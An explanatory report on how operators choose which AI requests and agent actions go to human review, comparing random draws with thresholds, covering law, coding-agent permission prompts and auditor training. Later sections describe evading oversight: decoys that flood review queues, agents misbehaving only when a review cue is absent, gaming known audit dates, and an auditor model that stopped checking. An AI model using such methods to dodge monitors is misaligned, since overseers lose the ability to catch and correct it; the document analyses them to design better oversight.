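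The 80% detection rate may not hold where almost everything reviewed is harmless. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

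*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't fully explain those rates, since tumours and well-hidden weapons are hard to see anyway. The laboratory comparison is better evidence of rarity's effect because only the frequency changed. However, the people in it were searching pictures, and a reviewer who has to read a customer's story and write down a reason may be less prone to the effect.

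If the effect did cut the detection rate from 80% to 50%, deterring abuse in the low band would take about 439 reviews a day instead of 274. A day of reviews that found nothing harmful would put the upper bound on the harmful share at 2.2% instead of 1.4%.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms. Other experiments suggest that motivation and attention matter. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention.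 That would favour shorter shifts over telling reviewers to be careful.

In a related remedy, airport software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. An operator could likewise put invented harmful requests into the review queue. Making one case in ten harmful would require adding about 67 to every 600 real harmless ones. But in the experiments, 10% still counted as rare, and reaching 50% would double the reviewers' work. Occasional bursts of invented requests are therefore more practical than a constant stream.

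Test cases also let the operator, who knows the right answers, measure the detection rate on which the deterrence rates and the estimates of missed harm depend. This may be their more valuable use. If reviewers recognise 80 of 100 test cases, the true rate for such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. The rate for real attacks may be lower, because attackers may use tricks that staff haven't thought of.

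### Is a lottery fair?

The main objection to random selection is that it treats people in the same position differently. If two customers with the same risk score ask for the same change on the same afternoon, one may get it at once while the other waits until evening, though neither did anything to deserve the difference. Critics of random tax audits add that the government burdens honest people while it neglects areas where it already knows people cheat.

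The random draw can be defended as fair because both customers had the same chance of review beforehand, and no employee could single one of them out. A threshold treats similar cases the same way, but its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. For example, someone who travels for work and always logs in from a new place may go to review every time.

The defence is weaker when review rates depend on the risk score. In the example, a high-band customer is about 20 times as likely to be reviewed as a low-band one, so only customers in the same band have the same chance of review. If the score overstates the risk of honest people in some group, they will be reviewed too often.

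Random reviews let the operator look for that bias. Because they include low-score requests, the operator can compare how often harmless requests from each group receive a high score. If it reviewed only requests above a threshold, it would have no reviewed low-score requests to use in that comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that models trained on selective labels may discriminate systematically.

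Random selection seems fair when it causes only a short wait and honest customers get the same result in the end. It is harder to defend when the delay itself causes harm, for example to someone locked out of a payment account on the day rent is due. Reviewers should take such cases first.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

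Random review doesn't satisfy this rule. If a lender's system refuses loans and sends a quarter of the refusals to a person, the other three-quarters are still automated decisions. The lender needs one of the exceptions for them, and those applicants must be able to get a human review even though they weren't randomly selected. A system that can only approve requests or escalate them complies more easily, because a person makes every refusal. That person has to make a real decision, because if they accept whatever the system suggests, the decision is still effectively automated.

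The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

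Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets separate rules on human oversight for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, override the output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to check every output, so random review could form part of the oversight. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

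These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. For high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. An assistant that resets passwords probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR could already apply if the assistant permanently closed someone's account without human involvement.

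## What is known from AI systems in use and under test?

AI companies have published some of their rules for choosing which cases a person reviews. These rules rely mostly on automatic flags, user reports and thresholds. No published trial appears to compare random escalation with a threshold in an AI service.

### How AI services pick cases for review

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says a customer's prompts can reach an employee if a classifier flags the content or if the account shows a pattern that looks like abuse. The employee confirms or corrects the finding, and Microsoft acts once the abuse passes a threshold. These reviews happen after the model has answered, so they aren't escalation in the strict sense. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring get no human review, which makes that approval valuable to anyone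 planning abuse.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines automatic detection with user reports and acts against whole accounts, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the second half.

About 3% of those later appeals succeeded. That rate is weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because more than 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. To estimate how much abuse the detectors missed, the company would have to check some accounts that nobody had flagged.

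*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) advises operators to add random audits to those that a threshold triggers, so that AI agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The paper doesn't test this advice.

The nearest experiments do not test random escalation. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares an AI auditor that reads all records of what agents did with one that reads only the records that trip a gate, and neither selects records at random. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the gate cut the amount of text the auditor processed by more than 80%, and the auditor still detected the harmful actions. But in the paper's main test, 14 of the gated audit's 59 detections occurred only because the auditing model refused to assess the record, which the researchers counted as a detection.

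*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies sampled human checks as a way to measure accuracy, not as a defense against adversaries. The researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a standard exam by the model's confidence and sampled from each group. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took the same number from each.

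A sample can be good enough for measurement but include too few high-risk requests to deter adversaries. In account support, proportional sampling would review 6% of high-band requests, far below the 62.5% needed for deterrence.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software on a user's computer. Both can ask the user for approval before running a risky command, which makes the user the reviewer. A harmful command may come from the agent itself or from instructions that someone planted in a file or web page the agent read.

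Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to read plans more carefully than prompts.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out what people miss. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

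A detection rate of 13.6% rules out deterrence in most of the cases considered so far. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the review rate needed to deter abuse is 147%, so abuse would stay profitable even if everything were reviewed. Adding these testers as reviewers after the classifier would hardly help either, because they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a real user would, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts. Still, neither point easily explains a gap this large.

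The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the agent asked about a random third of commands, and this kept people blocking 17% of the dangerous ones they were asked about, they would catch 5.7% of all dangerous commands. That is slightly more than the late-session 5%, with a third of the interruptions. Nobody has tested whether asking less often would keep people that alert.

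By June 2026, 62% of users had reduced interruptions by turning off permission checks at some point or telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. OpenAI lets Codex users approve a type of action for a whole session. This works like a held draw that came out in the agent's favour, because later actions of that type skip the reviewer.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default instead of prompts to the user. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code escalates at a fixed threshold, going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

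Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the change with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may edit files and run commands freely. A second AI model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Under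 the old rule, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

The sandbox boundary depends on what an action would do, so an action can't avoid review merely by looking innocent. The reviewing model denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of invented attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the model judged most of the extra misses too minor to block.

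But this system never reviews the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look benign. They recommend other kinds of monitoring alongside it.

Having people review a random 1% of the sandboxed actions would add about 93 reviews for every 10,000 actions. That is too many for a user to handle while working, but a company could have staff do the reviews afterwards. If staff found no harm in the sample from a million actions, the company could be 95% confident that they would recognise harm in fewer than about 0.03% of sandboxed actions. Neither company mentions a sample like this in its account of its system.

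### Flooding the reviewers

Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold rises with the human reviewers' backlog, and they illustrate the saving from adjusting it with a simulation of content moderation. In the simulation, ten tasks arrive each minute, and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 per minute, or six in total (printed as 7.5 in the paper). The AI's mistakes occasionally become twice as costly.

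| Policy | Average cost | Average number of cases with reviewers | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold moves with the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold moves with the backlog and the AI's reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The fixed threshold in this comparison was poorly chosen. If reviewers had only 0.22 cases on average, it must have escalated less than 3% of tasks. By the paper's cost figures, a fixed threshold that escalated 40% of tasks would cost about 24 a minute, less than the reported cost of any of the three policies. The simulation probably didn't use the best version of any of them, so it is weak evidence of how much a moving threshold saves.

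An adversary can also manipulate a moving threshold. Suppose the account-support operator reviews 600 requests a day, starting with the highest scores, which normally covers the high band and half of the middle one. Someone then sends 600 harmless requests a day that look extremely suspicious. The high band now holds 800 requests, so the threshold rises into that band and the 200 requests with the lowest scores there go through unread. A thief whose request is among those 200 gains 4, compared with at most 1 under the old threshold.

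Random review limits the damage. If the operator recalculated its equalising rates for the larger numbers, it would review 58% of the high band and 17% of the middle band. The thief's best average payoff would then be about 0.31.

An adversary risks little by sending decoys, because they contain nothing harmful and reviewers have no reason to penalize the sender. Wang and Rachev prove that if cases too risky to automate arrive faster than people can review them, no policy can keep both the queue and the risk under control. In their simulation, reviewers could handle six tasks a minute. If safety required a person to see the riskiest 40% of tasks, reviewers would get four a minute, so slightly more than two decoys a minute would exceed their capacity.

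Wang and Rachev also advise lowering the threshold automatically when monitoring shows that the AI has become less reliable. This makes sense for an ordinary fault, but an adversary who can trigger that change with strange inputs would fill the operator's review queue with harmless cases.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends responding to overload by slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. In account support, high-risk requests would wait until someone could read them. A flood of decoys would then delay honest customers but wouldn't let a thief through. The operator could reduce the delay by giving each account, or group of linked accounts, a small share of the queue, so that one sender's decoys would mostly hold up that sender's other requests.

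### When the AI model is the adversary

A thief who loses an account loses something useful, but it is less clear what a model loses when an operator restricts it. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a theoretical paper with an example about monitoring an AI agent, lists four things an operator might do after a bad signal: ask for evidence, confine the agent to a sandbox, retrain it or revoke its permissions. The example assumes that the agent loses some amount L from such a restriction, but doesn't measure L.

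During training, a penalty makes the behaviour that led to it less likely, whether or not the model anticipated the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only in this sense and don't assume that the model reasons about rewards. After training, a penalty can deter the model only if the model foresees it and has a goal that the penalty would frustrate. Nobody has a reliable way to measure L for a deployed model, so an operator should set review rates based on the harm they block and the faults they uncover, without relying on deterrence.

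Copies of a model share its flaws, so an operator who catches one harmful action can pause every copy and search the logs for the same behaviour. Suppose the copies take 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If people review 1% of actions at random and recognise 80% of the harmful ones, the first catch comes after 12.5 days on average, or about 125 harmful actions. At a 25% review rate, it comes after about five harmful actions. A low rate may be enough for a fault that often does a little harm, but it is no defence against a model that waits for one chance to do something irreversible.

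The shared policy also has a drawback. If one copy can exploit a gap in the checks, every other copy can too, even if the copies don't share information.

Training a model against a checker amounts to probing the checker on a large scale. In Agarwal and colleagues' main experiment, the audited model went through 6,000 training steps, each based on several attempts. Training will tend to favour any kind of bad answer that the checker never examines, even though nobody planned it. An operator that trains on its review results should keep some reviews out of training, so that it can still use them to find faults the model has learned to hide.

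### Reviews the model can't see coming

Models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite research showing that such models behave differently in tests than in real use, and conclude that one round of tests before release isn't enough and that oversight has to continue afterwards.

Random review of real work has an advantage over a staged test, because the case contains nothing artificial for the model to notice. But the review itself can still give a sign. Suppose people review 25% of an agent's actions, and some cue, such as a slower connection, appears in 90% of the cases that will go to a person and 10% of the others. When the cue is absent, the chance of review is

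0.25 × 0.1 / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 3.6%

An agent that misbehaved only when the cue was absent, as it would be for 70% of its actions, would face a review rate of 3.6% instead of 25%. A random draw for review can't leave such a cue if it is made only after the agent has proposed its action.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its system to a regulator every six months for six years. The regulator audits four of the 12 reports, chosen at random. The company wants to overstate the figure by five percentage points.

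If the company knows which four of its twelve reports the regulator will audit, it tells the truth in those and lies in the other eight, and the regulator never catches it. Drawing the audit dates at random makes no difference once the company has seen them. When the regulator keeps the dates private, it catches the company in all 30 simulated runs. On average, a company that always lies gets through 1.3 reports before the regulator catches it, and a company that guesses the audit dates and tells the truth on those gets through 2.1.

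The perfect score is mostly due to the number of ways to choose four reports from 12. There are 495, and the guessing company escapes only if it guesses exactly which four will be audited. A company that lied just once would be much harder to catch, since four random audits would find that lie only a third of the time. Burnat and Davidson didn't include such a company. Their model also has no gains or penalties, so it can't show whether a one-in-three chance of being caught would deter the lie.

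Even when the dates are private, a company can also evade detection by using a small sample. The regulator allows for sampling error, so it accepts a gap of up to about three points for a report based on 1,000 cases, and up to about ten points for one based on 100. A company that uses 100 cases can therefore misstate its results by five points without any audit detecting it. More audits don't help, but requiring a large enough minimum sample exposes the company at the first audit.

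Burnat and Davidson also tried a regulator that audits every report after seeing a suspicious gap. This fails if the company knows the regular audit dates, because it never shows a gap on those dates and so never triggers the extra audits. An operator that reviews an AI agent more often when the agent looks suspicious has the same problem if the agent can recognise the regular reviews.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

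Agarwal and colleagues went beyond simulated reports and trained language models to play both sides of an inspection game. One model, the solver, gets a programming problem and either submits code or declines. The other, the auditor, reads the problem and the code, then either writes a short test to expose a bug or stays silent. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Automatic tests show whether the code works, so the researchers know when the auditor has missed a bug.

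They gave each outcome a value for the people in charge: 1 for correct code that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for wrong code that it catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for wrong code that gets past the auditor. The models train on a separate set of rewards, which a controller chooses from a list of eight. One set, for example, increases the solver's penalty for being caught, and another rewards the auditor more for finding bugs.

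The controller picks a set of rewards, trains the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and measures the value of the results on other problems. It repeats this 80 times, favouring reward sets that have recently done well while still trying the others. Changing the rewards during training is meant to prevent a cycle in which the auditor becomes less strict as the solver improves, and the solver then gets worse. The table shows how often the solver submitted wrong code on 200 problems outside the training set.

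| Training method | Wrong code, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Controller adjusts the rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection, the solver trained with adjusted rewards submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed correctness rewards. Each method had only one training run, so luck could account for part of these differences.

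The solver improved mainly by declining problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, 85% of its answers failed, close to the original model's rate of wrong code. Among the problems it would have declined, 99% of its answers failed. Declining these problems was useful, but the solver declined so often on LiveCodeBench that it scored below the original model on the researchers' own scale of values. In account support, declining would mean passing the request to a person, so an agent trained this way could use up reviewers' time.

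A smaller auditor may be good enough. The researchers repeated the training with a 3-billion-parameter auditor, less than half the size of the solver, and the pair reached an average value of 0.17. The final equal-sized pair scored 0.21 in a similar test.

#### The auditor that stopped checking

Midway through training under the fixed default rewards, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of the code it received. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct code had become common, so checking no longer earned enough reward to be worthwhile.

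That may not be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on new problems were still wrong at the end. The default rewards also let the auditor stay silent without risking a penalty. Silence earned 0.05 when the code was correct and lost nothing when it was wrong, while catching a bug earned 1, a false alarm lost 1, and a badly formed test lost 2. A human reviewer who has to justify every refusal but never hears about a missed fraud has similar incentives.

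In an appendix that has changed since the paper first appeared, Agarwal and colleagues propose random review as a remedy. A judge, who could be a person, examines every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of those it doesn't. The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are final, so neither model knows the result beforehand. If the judge finds an error that the auditor did not flag, both models can be penalized.

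The random share sets a minimum chance of review that the auditor can't lower by staying silent. But that minimum may deter very little. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the judge also sees a random 5% of the rest. The judge recognises 80% of the wrong answers it sees and mistakes 5% of the correct ones for wrong. A wrong answer then has a 62% chance of reaching the judge and a correct one 14.5%, so giving a wrong answer instead of a correct one raises the chance of a penalty by

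0.62 × 0.8 − 0.145 × 0.05 = 49 percentage points

If the auditor stops flagging anything, the difference falls to 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.05), or 3.75 percentage points, and the penalty would have to be about 13 times as large to deter the solver equally well. Random review at 5% is therefore more useful for detecting and penalizing an auditor that has stopped flagging than for deterring the solver on its own.

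Agarwal and colleagues also warn that answers no judge has seen shouldn't go into the training data as correct, and that anyone estimating overall quality has to weight each judged answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection. They didn't run the protocol, so it is unknown whether a random share would have kept the silent auditor working.

### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose applying security games to AI oversight at three stages, but haven't tested any of the proposals. One stage is training, where attackers can target the human ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer. Corrupting 1% to 5% of these ratings can shift the model's behaviour, and attackers can evade a filter with fixed rules by staying just inside the rules. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest rechecking ratings partly at random, concentrating on those that could do the most damage.

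Before a model's release, the same method would divide a limited number of reviewers among subjects such as coding, medicine and law. After release, it would assign tasks to several models, on the assumption that attackers look for tasks handled by a weaker model.

The proposals assume that attackers know the audit policy. Kim and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but defend it as a cautious choice, since people paid to rate answers can often learn which work gets rechecked. A policy that works when attackers know part of it should usually also work when they know less.

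Finding the payoffs will be harder. Los Angeles airport had eight terminals, and experts could say what an attack on each would be worth. A general-purpose model has no such list of targets. Its failures may be subtle or delayed, and Kim and colleagues expect the payoffs to shift quickly as models and attackers change. They suggest learning the payoffs while the system runs, but don't yet have a method.

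Kim and colleagues also use the "attacker" to represent unintentional failures. A model's mistakes in medicine won't move to law when more reviewers start reading its medical answers, so for such failures, reviewers should read the cases with the highest expected harm.
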